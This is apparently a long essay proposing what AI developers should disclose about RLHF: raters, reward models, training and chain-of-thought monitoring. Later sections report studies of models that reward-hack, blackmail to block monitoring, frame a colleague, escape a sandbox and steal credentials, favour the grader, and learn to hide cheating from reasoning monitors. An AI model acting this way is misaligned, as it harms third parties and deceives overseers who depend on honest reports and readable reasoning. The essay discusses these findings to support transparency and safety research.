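If the developer reports only the pooled 70%, readers can't tell that there are two camps. A crowd in which every rater had a 70% chance of preferring A would produce the same figure and the same score gap, but recruiting different people from that crowd would change nothing. The overall agreement rate doesn't help either, because two raters picked at random agree 58% of the time in both crowds. The difference appears only in comparisons across groups, where a rater from group 1 and a rater from group 2 agree just 38% of the time. A useful disclosure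 therefore gives preferences, or at least agreement, by group.

### Evidence from real raters

Real groups usually differ less than these two, but they do differ. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked about their backgrounds and values. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

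Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the models depended on whose ratings they counted. Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 dropped four places among people in the US, llama-7b dropped seven in Asia, and mistral-7b gained seven in Africa. Some of this is chance, since even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

One study simulated giving a small panel the power to choose one model for everybody. In the US sample, a panel of 100 white participants seemed to pick models that pleased the whole population slightly more, on average, than a representative panel of 100 did. But non-white participants were worse off with the white panel's choices. A company that reported only average satisfaction would have presented the all-white panel as the better choice.

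Kirk and colleagues chose among finished models, whereas Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained new ones in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then used direct preference optimisation to train copies of seven open models on different groups' ratings. Answers from models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than answers from models trained on men's. Training on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, or from white rather than Black participants, raised a score for emotional awareness by about 5 points.

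The effects are modest. An AI model did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time, which is a little imprecise for measuring gaps this small, but the direction of the effects was the same across all seven models. The result makes it hard to argue that where a company recruits its raters doesn't matter.

### What the raters are told

A developer can recruit a representative group of raters and then tell them what to prefer. In the instructions they published for their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, except when one answer is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as therapy or a loan application. Reasonable people could disagree about this exception, and they can debate it because OpenAI published it. The team also changed its instructions during the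 project, so a single undated copy would not show which ratings followed which version.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defines what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train Meta's chatbots. According to the Reuters text in Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, the document permitted chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them.

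None of the other entries in the table would have exposed this. Contractors who applied the rule carefully would have agreed with each other and passed every quality check, and the statement "Raters follow detailed safety standards" would have been true. Willison (2025) wrote that he understood why Meta had kept the leaked document confidential, but that such documents are some of the best accounts of how these systems can be expected to behave. A written rule doesn't prove that the chatbot was affected. Outsiders would need the rule to know to look for an effect, and the ratings to measure it.

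Publishing the instructions given to raters could let people game them. A dishonest applicant could study them before a screening test, and a user looking for weak spots could learn what raters tolerate. This danger is plausible, though the case for it seems to rest on reasoning rather than known incidents. The instructions are also hard to keep secret, because a large workforce of contractors has to read them. Someone who wanted to cheat would benefit more from seeing the trick questions that developers mix into the work to catch careless raters. A developer can publish the instructions and show only auditors the trick questions and any worked examples that are dangerous in themselves, such as a detailed answer about making a weapon.

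### Which prompts and answers they see

Raters can only express preferences about differences between the answers they are shown. If both answers to every question about religion are equally secular, the developer learns nothing about whether people want secular answers.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds how paired answers typically differ and estimates which differences predict the answer raters prefer. The paper applies it to seven public datasets. Participants in two of these, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about their values. In PRISM, the paired answers differed mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the subject. In Community Alignment, they differed in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment. This is probably because PRISM's answers came from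 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from a single model that was prompted for four answers with "diverse values". A disclosure that lists the prompts but not how the developer generated the answers therefore gives an incomplete account of what the raters were judging.

Raters' preferences also vary with where the feedback is collected. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, an answer that refused the request was 31 percentage points less likely to win than one that didn't, after adjusting for length. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset, the answer that went along with a violent or illegal request was 14 points less likely to win. Reddit users liked slang and jokes, which the raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked. Movva and colleagues point out that these are correlations, but a model can still learn from them. Developers often mix datasets, so one that says it used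 "a mixture of public preference data" may have trained its model both to refuse dangerous requests and to go along with them, and outsiders couldn't tell in what proportion.

### How often they agree

InstructGPT's raters, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second set of contractors, whom Ouyang and colleagues hired without the test, agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. Neither figure shows whether the raters disagreed over harmless matters of style or over serious ones such as medical advice.

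Experts don't necessarily give consistent ratings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists with similar training used the same guide to score 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the raters. Researchers often treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable value, but the psychiatrists' figures ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

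In interviews, one of the three expert raters put safety first, another put keeping the patient engaged first, and the third paid most attention to culture. Averaging their scores would produce a compromise that perhaps none of them would recognise as good care. Three people can't represent psychiatry, but the study shows that writing "expert-rated" on a disclosure form is not enough. Jafari and colleagues also cite a review which found that most major RLHF papers give no figures for agreement between raters in their methods.

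How a developer handles disagreements between raters may matter more than who disagreed. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings after handling disagreements in five ways. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, and taking the majority view by 0.158. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by just 0.039. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so this last method discards most of the data, which may partly explain its weaker result. Lack of data is a less likely explanation for the result of majority voting, which should leave about as many examples as averaging does. These gaps are larger than those between men's and women's ratings in the same study. A company that fully reports its raters' backgrounds can therefore still omit the decision that had the larger effect.

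Forced choices can also create disagreement where there is little. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had 20 Malaysians mark each of three answers to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Three people judged each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

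The 79% figure alone doesn't show different cultural perspectives, though Chua and colleagues read it as a sign of them. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The safer conclusion is that most of the answers were good enough, and that a training method that records one winner per prompt loses this information.

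A rater may also have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some responses carry no signal, because people asked to choose will do so even when they have no underlying preference. A developer could check by showing some raters the same pair twice, several days apart. Raters who keep giving the same minority answer probably mean it, while those who switch probably don't much care. The share who switch would be cheap to measure and informative to publish.

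The same questions apply when an AI model does the rating. *RAR^2* (2026), which describes a way of training on AI-scored rubrics, reports more than 95% agreement with human experts. That average is high, but it is weak evidence of agreement on contested subjects. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that AI models match individual raters less often where people disagree among themselves. This is partly unavoidable, because no single answer can match everyone in a divided group. In the example above, an AI judge that always picked A would match 70% of the raters in the first row and 40% in the last.

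Automated judges also conflict with each other. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), the GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, often contradict those of a specialised reward model, though this doesn't establish which is wrong. A developer that uses an AI judge should name it, publish the judge's principles and report how well its judgments match people's on subjects where people disagree.

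### Quality checks and sabotage

To judge the risk of feedback poisoning, in which members of the public plant bad ratings, an outsider would need to know how much of the preference data comes from the public and how much of it a single person could supply. Ouyang and colleagues took no more than 200 prompts from any one account, which is about 0.6% of the 33,000 prompts used for the reward model. That stops a lone troublemaker. But somebody with 50 accounts could have supplied 30%, so a cap means little unless the developer also says how it checks that accounts belong to different people. (The risk was smaller in this case, because paid contractors did the ranking.)

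A developer could go further by planting hostile votes in a trial run and reporting how many it took to change the reward model's scores. It could safely publish that number, but it should give the exact patterns its filters detect only to auditors, because those patterns would help an attacker.

Filters against saboteurs would not have caught the ChatGPT users who enjoyed flattery, or the LMArena visitors who voted against refusals, probably without coordinating. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, the resulting model scored 37% higher on a safety test with no loss of general performance. Cleaning the data can make a model safer, but a developer could use the same technique to delete opinions it doesn't like, so a report on quality checks should include what the developer relabelled or removed, and why.

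### Pay and protection

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya, through a contractor, less than $2 an hour to label disturbing text for a safety filter. This was not RLHF in the strict sense, because the workers were not comparing chatbot answers, but the report made the labour behind chatbots a public issue.

Three years later, Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) described Kenyan workers as still underpaid for training AI, moderating content and working behind sex chatbots. Some of them have formed a Data Labelers Association. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), by the research group SOMO, calls the work essential but largely precarious and invisible. In December 2026, Dachwitz's *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* reported on Data Workers United, a new initiative to connect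 such workers across countries.

The problem also exists in rich countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, covers data workers in the US. Its complaints include low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for tasks, unclear performance measures and a lack of mental health protection, although the workers value the flexibility. Some raters are now highly educated. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees who can't find other jobs.

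Much of this evidence comes from journalists and organisations that campaign for workers, and it is better at showing that bad conditions exist than how common they are. Readers also cannot connect it to a particular chatbot, which disclosure by developers would allow. If developers disclosed only an hourly rate, though, it could mislead. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 30 hours, and spends another 10 on unpaid training and waiting, earns $11.25 an hour.

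Satisfaction surveys also have limits. Seventeen of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who responded to one agreed that their pay was fair, but the respondents probably didn't include people who had quit or failed the screening test. Kirk and colleagues stated the pay directly: £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

Raters' working conditions could also affect the model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session systematically distort the ratings, and that the reward model learns the distortion. For example, if tired or hurried people favour whichever answer looks tidier at a glance, hiring more of them under the same conditions won't cancel the error. Even readers with no interest in labour rights therefore have a reason to want figures on hours and time per task.

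### Users' chats and clicks

Users of a chatbot may give feedback without thinking of themselves as raters. OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers of its Playground, a web page for trying out models. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI repeatedly notified these customers that it could train on their data. The team left out data from customers who had built OpenAI's models into their own products, and filtered personal details out of the training prompts.

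OpenAI's more recent public statement gives much less detail. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, notes that the company's summary of its training data lists "human-labelled and user data" among its sources. That phrase covers a contractor's careful ranking, a private conversation and an absent-minded click on a thumbs-up button. A developer can also start training on users' votes without mentioning it in the release notes, as happened with GPT-4o. Users deciding whether to opt out would want to know whether the company trains on the text of chats, on votes or on behaviour such as how soon people come back. A notice when one of these uses begins would be more useful than a permanent line in the terms of service.

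### Raters' privacy

Publishing more detail about raters also puts them at more risk. The InstructGPT survey had 19 respondents, and its table lists 5% of them, or one person, as Zimbabwean. A colleague who recognised that person couldn't look up their age or education, because the table gives each characteristic separately. The colleague could have done so if OpenAI had published the same data as one row per rater.

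Kirk and colleagues published profiles of individual participants because researchers need them to study how people's backgrounds relate to their preferences. They replaced names with codes, obtained consent, checked for identifying details and banned attempts to unmask participants, but they acknowledge that privacy risks remain. Volunteers in a study can accept that risk more freely than people who need the work. For paid raters, a developer could publish totals, with very small groups merged, and let auditors examine the individual records in confidence.

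A badly written standard could also push companies to collect more information about their raters. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) reports accusations that Scale AI, one of the firms that supplied InstructGPT's raters, spied on people who train AI. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they couldn't legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, and relied on a voluntary, anonymous survey to describe them afterwards. A standard could require the same kind of survey and have developers report the response rate, so that readers know how many raters the figures leave out, which was about half for InstructGPT.

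## What should be disclosed about reward models and fine-tuning?

Two developers could start with the same ratings and end up with quite different chatbots. Ratings affect a chatbot only through training, first of the reward model and then of the policy, and both steps add influences that have nothing to do with the raters. To judge a reward model, an outsider would need to know its base model, its training loss, how the developer handled disputed ratings, how well it predicts choices left out of its training, what happened when testers tried to fool it, and which other scores the developer combined with its scores.

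### The base model

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it has already absorbed associations from a vast amount of text before it is trained on any ratings. To look for these associations, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one, and there were about 128,000 possible answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. One developer had built reward models on both, using the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

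Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was a fluke. They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest, and psychologists' lists of words about agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed.

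The team then trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Closing most of it seemed to take at least 100,000 comparisons. Even with that many, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both.

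An outsider who knows the name of the base model therefore knows which leanings to look for, but not whether they remain after the training on ratings. One-word answers also differ greatly from a real conversation about something like leaving a job to care for a parent. A company that builds on its own secret base model reveals almost nothing by naming it, but it could run the word test and publish the rankings instead.

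### Loss, disagreement and accuracy

Most developers train reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss described in the first section. Disclosing the loss doesn't show which ratings the developer used, and the choice of ratings can matter more than the loss. In the toxicity experiment by Ali and colleagues, keeping every rating had about six times the effect of keeping only the undisputed ones.

To measure accuracy, developers hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Readers need the raters' own rate of agreement to interpret the result, because a reward model can't match every rater when raters disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of answers was equally contested, with a share p of raters on the majority side, the agreement rate would be p² + (1 − p)².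 A perfect reward model would then match p, or about 84%, of choices. But if the raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, a perfect reward model would match only 72.6%. An accuracy of 73% could therefore be the best possible or about 11 points below it. Agreement rates for individual topics would help readers tell which.

Public benchmarks avoid much of this problem by using questions whose answers are clearly better or worse. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best model averaged 84.1%, with 96.7% on safety and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The designers left out safety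 questions where users might disagree about what a model should do, so a high safety score is little evidence of how a reward model judges contested refusals.

One domain, called Ties, tests whether a reward model favors some correct answers over other equally good ones. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. A good reward model scores all seven above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gaps among the right ones. If it scored "red" far above "green", a chatbot trained on it could answer "red" every time.

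How well a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts the quality of a chatbot depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to a range of test questions, and the quality of the picks correlated strongly with the benchmark scores (0.87). When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. Some of the highest scorers hardly helped because they had started from a different model than the policy had. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct also did badly with a Tülu 3 policy, although both come from the same Llama base model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with poorer results after training. RewardBench 2 remains in use,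 and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) applies it to AI judges. A developer that quotes a RewardBench 2 score should also say whether the reward model and the policy started from the same model.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. A reward model that scores a candid answer 0.1 above a flattering one counts as correct, and so does one that scores it 2 above. If the developer then adds a second signal that scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher, as OpenAI may in effect have done with GPT-4o, the candid answer keeps the higher total only with the second reward model. Disclosing accuracy is therefore no substitute for disclosing the weight and typical spread of each signal.

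### Searching for flaws

Benchmarks sample the answers chatbots ordinarily give, while adversarial testers look for unusual answers that score far too high or too low. In the 2025 word test, one Gemma-based reward model placed "blacks" among its lowest-scoring answers, alongside "killers" and "massacres". Christian and colleagues found that references to several groups, including gay people and Jews, scored badly, and suspect that training against harmful content caused this. Raters presumably reject hateful answers, so a reward model could learn to penalise the names of the groups those answers attack. A chatbot trained on such scores might avoid mentioning these groups even in reply to harmless questions about them. The word test can't show whether this happens, but it gives outsiders a reason to check.

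A report on adversarial testing should say who did the testing, how long they had, what kinds of flaw they found and how many the developer fixed. Without these details, readers can't tell whether "We found no serious problems" reflects a sound reward model or a brief test. The list of unfixed flaws is better shared only with auditors, because a public list could end up in the training text of other models and help them learn to exploit those flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a model about known errors in reward models and then trained it to exploit them.

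### When more training makes the chatbot worse

Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce answers that score well, whether or not the answers are good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this goes on too long. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used 90% of the labels to train smaller, imperfect reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each one. They could check the gold score, which was the experiment's standard for how good an answer really was, at any point.

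The copy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, then levelled off and fell. For the simplest method, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far the answers have moved. The constants α and β depend on the reward model (this β is not the drift penalty of the first section). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers gives a gold score of 0.83, the best of 150 gives 1.00, and the best of 60,000 gives 0.66. Someone who watched only the copy's score would think the best of 60,000 was the best of the three. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, R = d(α − β log d), with its own constants.

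Bigger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In these experiments, the drift penalty worked like stopping the training early. For any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. The team warns that this finding may depend on its settings. Still, it suggests that where on the curve the training stopped is more useful to disclose than the strength of the penalty.

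A developer can report whether a training run has gone too far by having people compare answers from several points in the run with the starting model's answers, and publishing the results next to the reward model's scores. If the scores rise while people's approval falls, the run has gone too far. The comparisons must not come from the same source as the reward model's training labels. For example, an AI judge that supplied those labels can't be used to check them.

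The gold model's labels in Gao and colleagues' study were consistent, unlike those of human raters, so their exact curves may not carry over to human feedback. The general shape has held up better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model, so a developer who uses direct preference optimisation should publish a curve too. Retraining the reward model on fresh answers as the policy changes can help, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this depends on how the developer updates the model and what data they carry over. A developer who says only that they regularly retrain their reward model therefore gives little assurance.

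### Cheating that spreads

A model can also score well by exploiting a flaw in an automatic test, which researchers call reward hacking. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, showed that its effects can extend well beyond sloppy code. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong, so honest solutions failed. The model's instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run.

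By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then tested them in quite different situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system for monitoring AI. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a colleague for breaking securities rules, which would lead the firm to expand its AI trading. An AI auditor also tested for eight other kinds of misbehaviour. The combined misbehaviour score rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never did.

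When the researchers added a line to the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still learned to cheat but scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that hadn't. Jose and Stastny mention an earlier replication that found no measurable benefit from such a line. The researchers then tried to get the same result by first training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model described reward hacking more favourably, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the models that had never seen the documents (its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36). A disclosure that gave only the tasks and the rate of cheating would not have revealed either effect.

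Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude Opus-class model on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never attacked anything without permission. The trained model seemed well behaved, however, in tests with no obvious grader to satisfy. The researchers chose the exploitable environments deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces this behaviour. But it does mean that good results on ordinary behaviour tests can't replace a report on the training tasks. Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its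 pre-release checks "did not warn us" of severe misalignment in its models.

For automatically checked tasks, a developer should report how many tasks it inspected for loopholes, how many had them, how often the model still exploited them at the end of training, and what instructions it gave the model about cheating. A low figure may only mean that the inspectors missed subtle cases, so the developer should also describe how they inspected the tasks.

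### Training stages, principles and rules

A description of fine-tuning should list, in order, every stage after the base model, with each stage's data, objective and starting model. The order matters because a stage's effect can depend on what came before it, as it did with Jose and Stastny's documents. The list shows which stages a developer has tested separately and where to look when something goes wrong, though it won't let anyone predict the chatbot's behaviour.

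When an AI model does the judging, readers need to be able to compare the text of its principles or rubrics with the developer's behaviour specification. Suppose the specification tells a chatbot to point out flaws in users' plans, but the rubric gives two points for an encouraging tone and one for naming a flaw. An encouraging answer that ignores the flaw then scores higher than a blunt one that names it, and training reinforces the encouraging answer. This mismatch can arise unintentionally when one team writes the specification and another writes the rubric.

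There is some evidence that trained models side with the grader in such conflicts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented articles in which the grader rewards a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. For the other copy they swapped the preferences. The measure was

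grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader rewards it) − (rate when the grader rewards the opposite)

The gap grew over the training run, while similar gaps between users, leadership and an invented EU law stayed small. The team checked the method on an open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. That model's gap was 86 points for one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In two other tests, the honesty of the late o3 version depended heavily on whether the articles had described honesty as rewarded. This run left out safety training, so a released model might do better.

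That result complicates any claim that a model follows its specification. The usual test is to write prompts on which a rule makes a difference and have people or an AI judge mark the answers. A useful report gives the failures for each rule, the number of prompts, and the rules that nobody tested, because a model with an overall pass rate of 98% could still break one important rule constantly. Even a model that passes all 300 tests of a rule could fail on about 1% of similar prompts, at 95% confidence, which would mean many failures for a popular chatbot. If the same AI judge marked the answers in training and in the test, the pass rate partly measures how well the model has learned to produce answers that judge favors. A model that behaves well only when it detects a grader will also pass.

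Developers should make tests harder to recognize as tests. They should also run the same tests on the old and new versions of a model, so that readers can see what changed even if the absolute scores make both look better than they are. Developers also need changelogs for both their disclosure documents and their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview opens with a dated list of corrections to the document, one of which removed a quotation that had come from a different model. This is good practice, but users would also want a changelog for the model, like the one in a Reward Report, that covers its reward weights, judge principles and training tasks.

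### Reward applied to written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Developers use it to catch misbehaviour, since a model that is about to cheat often writes that it will. Penalising such passages in training can remove this warning without stopping the misbehaviour.

Suppose that a model gets 1 point for passing a test, and honest attempts pass 40% of the time, for an average of 0.4. Cheating always passes, so it earns 1 point whether or not the reasoning mentions it. The developer then subtracts 0.8 whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning. Cheating openly now earns 0.2, which is less than honest work earns, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. Training will discourage open cheating and may push the model towards honest work for a while, but the highest reward still goes to a model that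 cheats and writes innocent-looking reasoning. The monitor would then stop raising alarms, and the developer may think that the model has stopped cheating.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this kind of pressure the best-documented cause of reasoning that hides what a model is doing. Developers also apply it by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The Opus 4.6 system card did report exposed reasoning, but from a separate error that affected far fewer training episodes. Because even a candid disclosure can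 turn out to be incomplete, a standard should require developers to correct earlier disclosures when they discover new information.

OpenAI found similar accidents in training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but couldn't rule out subtler effects. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the additional concern the accident would have caused. None of this establishes how much exposure does harm, so developers have reason to report the share of training episodes affected, the stage at which they occurred and what the reward penalised, not just whether an accident happened.

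### Five indicators for written reasoning

Davies and Bearman drew up 21 things that developers could disclose about chains of thought. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, whether a method of measurement exists, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily the developer could collect it, and how likely companies are to agree. They then chose five indicators, one for each condition that monitoring depends on:

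- Access and architecture: whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning, and whether the model's design lets it do complex reasoning without writing it down.
- Naturalness: how easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4.
- Faithfulness: whether the text reflects the computation behind the answer. One test plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether the reasoning admits to using it. Others alter or reword the reasoning to see whether performance drops.
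- Detection: what share of harmful behaviour slips past the monitor.
- Uplift: how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

By October 2026, at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported each indicator, but none had reported the full set. Most of this reporting was partial. All three companies earned a mark for full disclosure on uplift, but on the other four indicators each had disclosed only part of what Davies and Bearman ask for. The companies also use different tests, so their figures are hard to compare. The scores behind the selection are also rough, because one author assigned them and another reviewed them, and the scale defines only its end points.

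Reward on reasoning is not among the five. It got the top mark for informativeness but only 12 points out of 25, because outsiders can't verify it and companies regard their training methods as sensitive. Davies and Bearman prefer to measure the damage directly, for example by comparing faithfulness before and after post-training. Those measurements are needed, since OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, and a decline can come from a new architecture as well as from a bad reward. But the case for leaving out reward on reasoning looks weak. Anthropic's 8% figure gave competitors very little to copy, and an auditor with access to training logs could check such a figure. Developers that report both the exposure and the damage would also help researchers find out how much exposure it takes to change the reasoning.

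### A model disclosure

The form below contains invented entries for an imaginary assistant called Wren 2.1. A real company would replace everything in the right-hand column. Information about raters would go in a separate part, similar to the table in the previous section. Several entries are unflattering, as some probably would be on any form filled in honestly.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Wren 2.1, released 14 October 2026; form corrected 2 November (see "Reward on reasoning") |
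| Changes since 2.0 | New AI judge for health questions; reward model retrained; 6,000 coding tasks added |
| Training stages, in order | 1. Imitation of 180,000 written answers. 2. Reinforcement learning on 40,000 maths and coding tasks. 3. Reinforcement learning on 60,000 general prompts |
| Reward model | Started from Wren as it stood after stage 2, as the stage 3 policy did; 240,000 comparisons; Bradley-Terry loss; every rating kept, including disputed ones |
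| Accuracy | 74% on 12,000 held-out comparisons, where pairs of raters agreed 70% of the time; 61% on medical questions |
| Adversarial testing | Two outside testers, three weeks; 14 kinds of flaw found, 11 fixed; long answers still score too high |
| Combined reward in stage 3 | 1.0 × reward model (typical spread 1.2) + 0.3 × AI judge (typical spread 0.8); users' votes not used |
| Effect of further training | At steps 500, 1,000 and 1,500 the reward model's average score was 1.1, 1.9 and 2.4; people preferred Wren to the starting model 63%, 66% and 61% of the time; we released step 1,000 |
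| AI judge | Name and version of the judge; full principles attached; matches people on 88% of pairs, and on 67% where people are divided |
| Behaviour specification | 40 rules, 37 tested with 300 prompts each; people marked the answers; worst result: drops a correct answer in 11% of cases when the user objects (8% in version 2.0) |
| Loopholes in training tasks | 2,000 of 40,000 tasks inspected, 70 with loopholes; cheating in 1.5% of attempts at the end of stage 2; instructions to the model attached |
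| Reward on reasoning | None intended; on 30 October we found that an error had exposed the reasoning in 0.6% of stage 3 episodes to the AI judge; effects under study |
| Tests of reasoning | Legibility 3.4 out of 4; the monitor catches 91% of planted misbehaviour with the reasoning and 72% without it; faithfulness results attached |
| For auditors only | Reward model, training logs, raw reasoning, details of the three unfixed flaws |

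## What do developers disclose now?

None of the leading chatbot companies appears to publish anything as detailed as the form for Wren. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measurement of what they do publish. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many uses, and the best known are those behind chatbots. The 2025 index is the third edition, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A more recent review by the non-profit Partnership on AI also covers 13 providers, but according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), it covers what companies report after release, such as usage and incidents, not training.

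The index scored models that companies were offering in May 2025. Most have since been replaced, so the index is better evidence of the companies' disclosure habits than of what they disclose about their newest products.

### How the index works

Wan and colleagues wrote 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Each has a definition, notes on what counts as enough, and a sample answer that would earn the point. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, including data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about problems.

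The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write their own reports. The team wrote reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched the companies' websites. Two team members then scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by 9.71 points to 40.69.

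A low score can mean that a company is secretive or that it didn't write its own report. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. To separate the two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something public with or without a report, such as downloadable weights. The gap on those indicators was much smaller, 4.6 points against 3.5. Both explanations are probably partly true.

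### The scores

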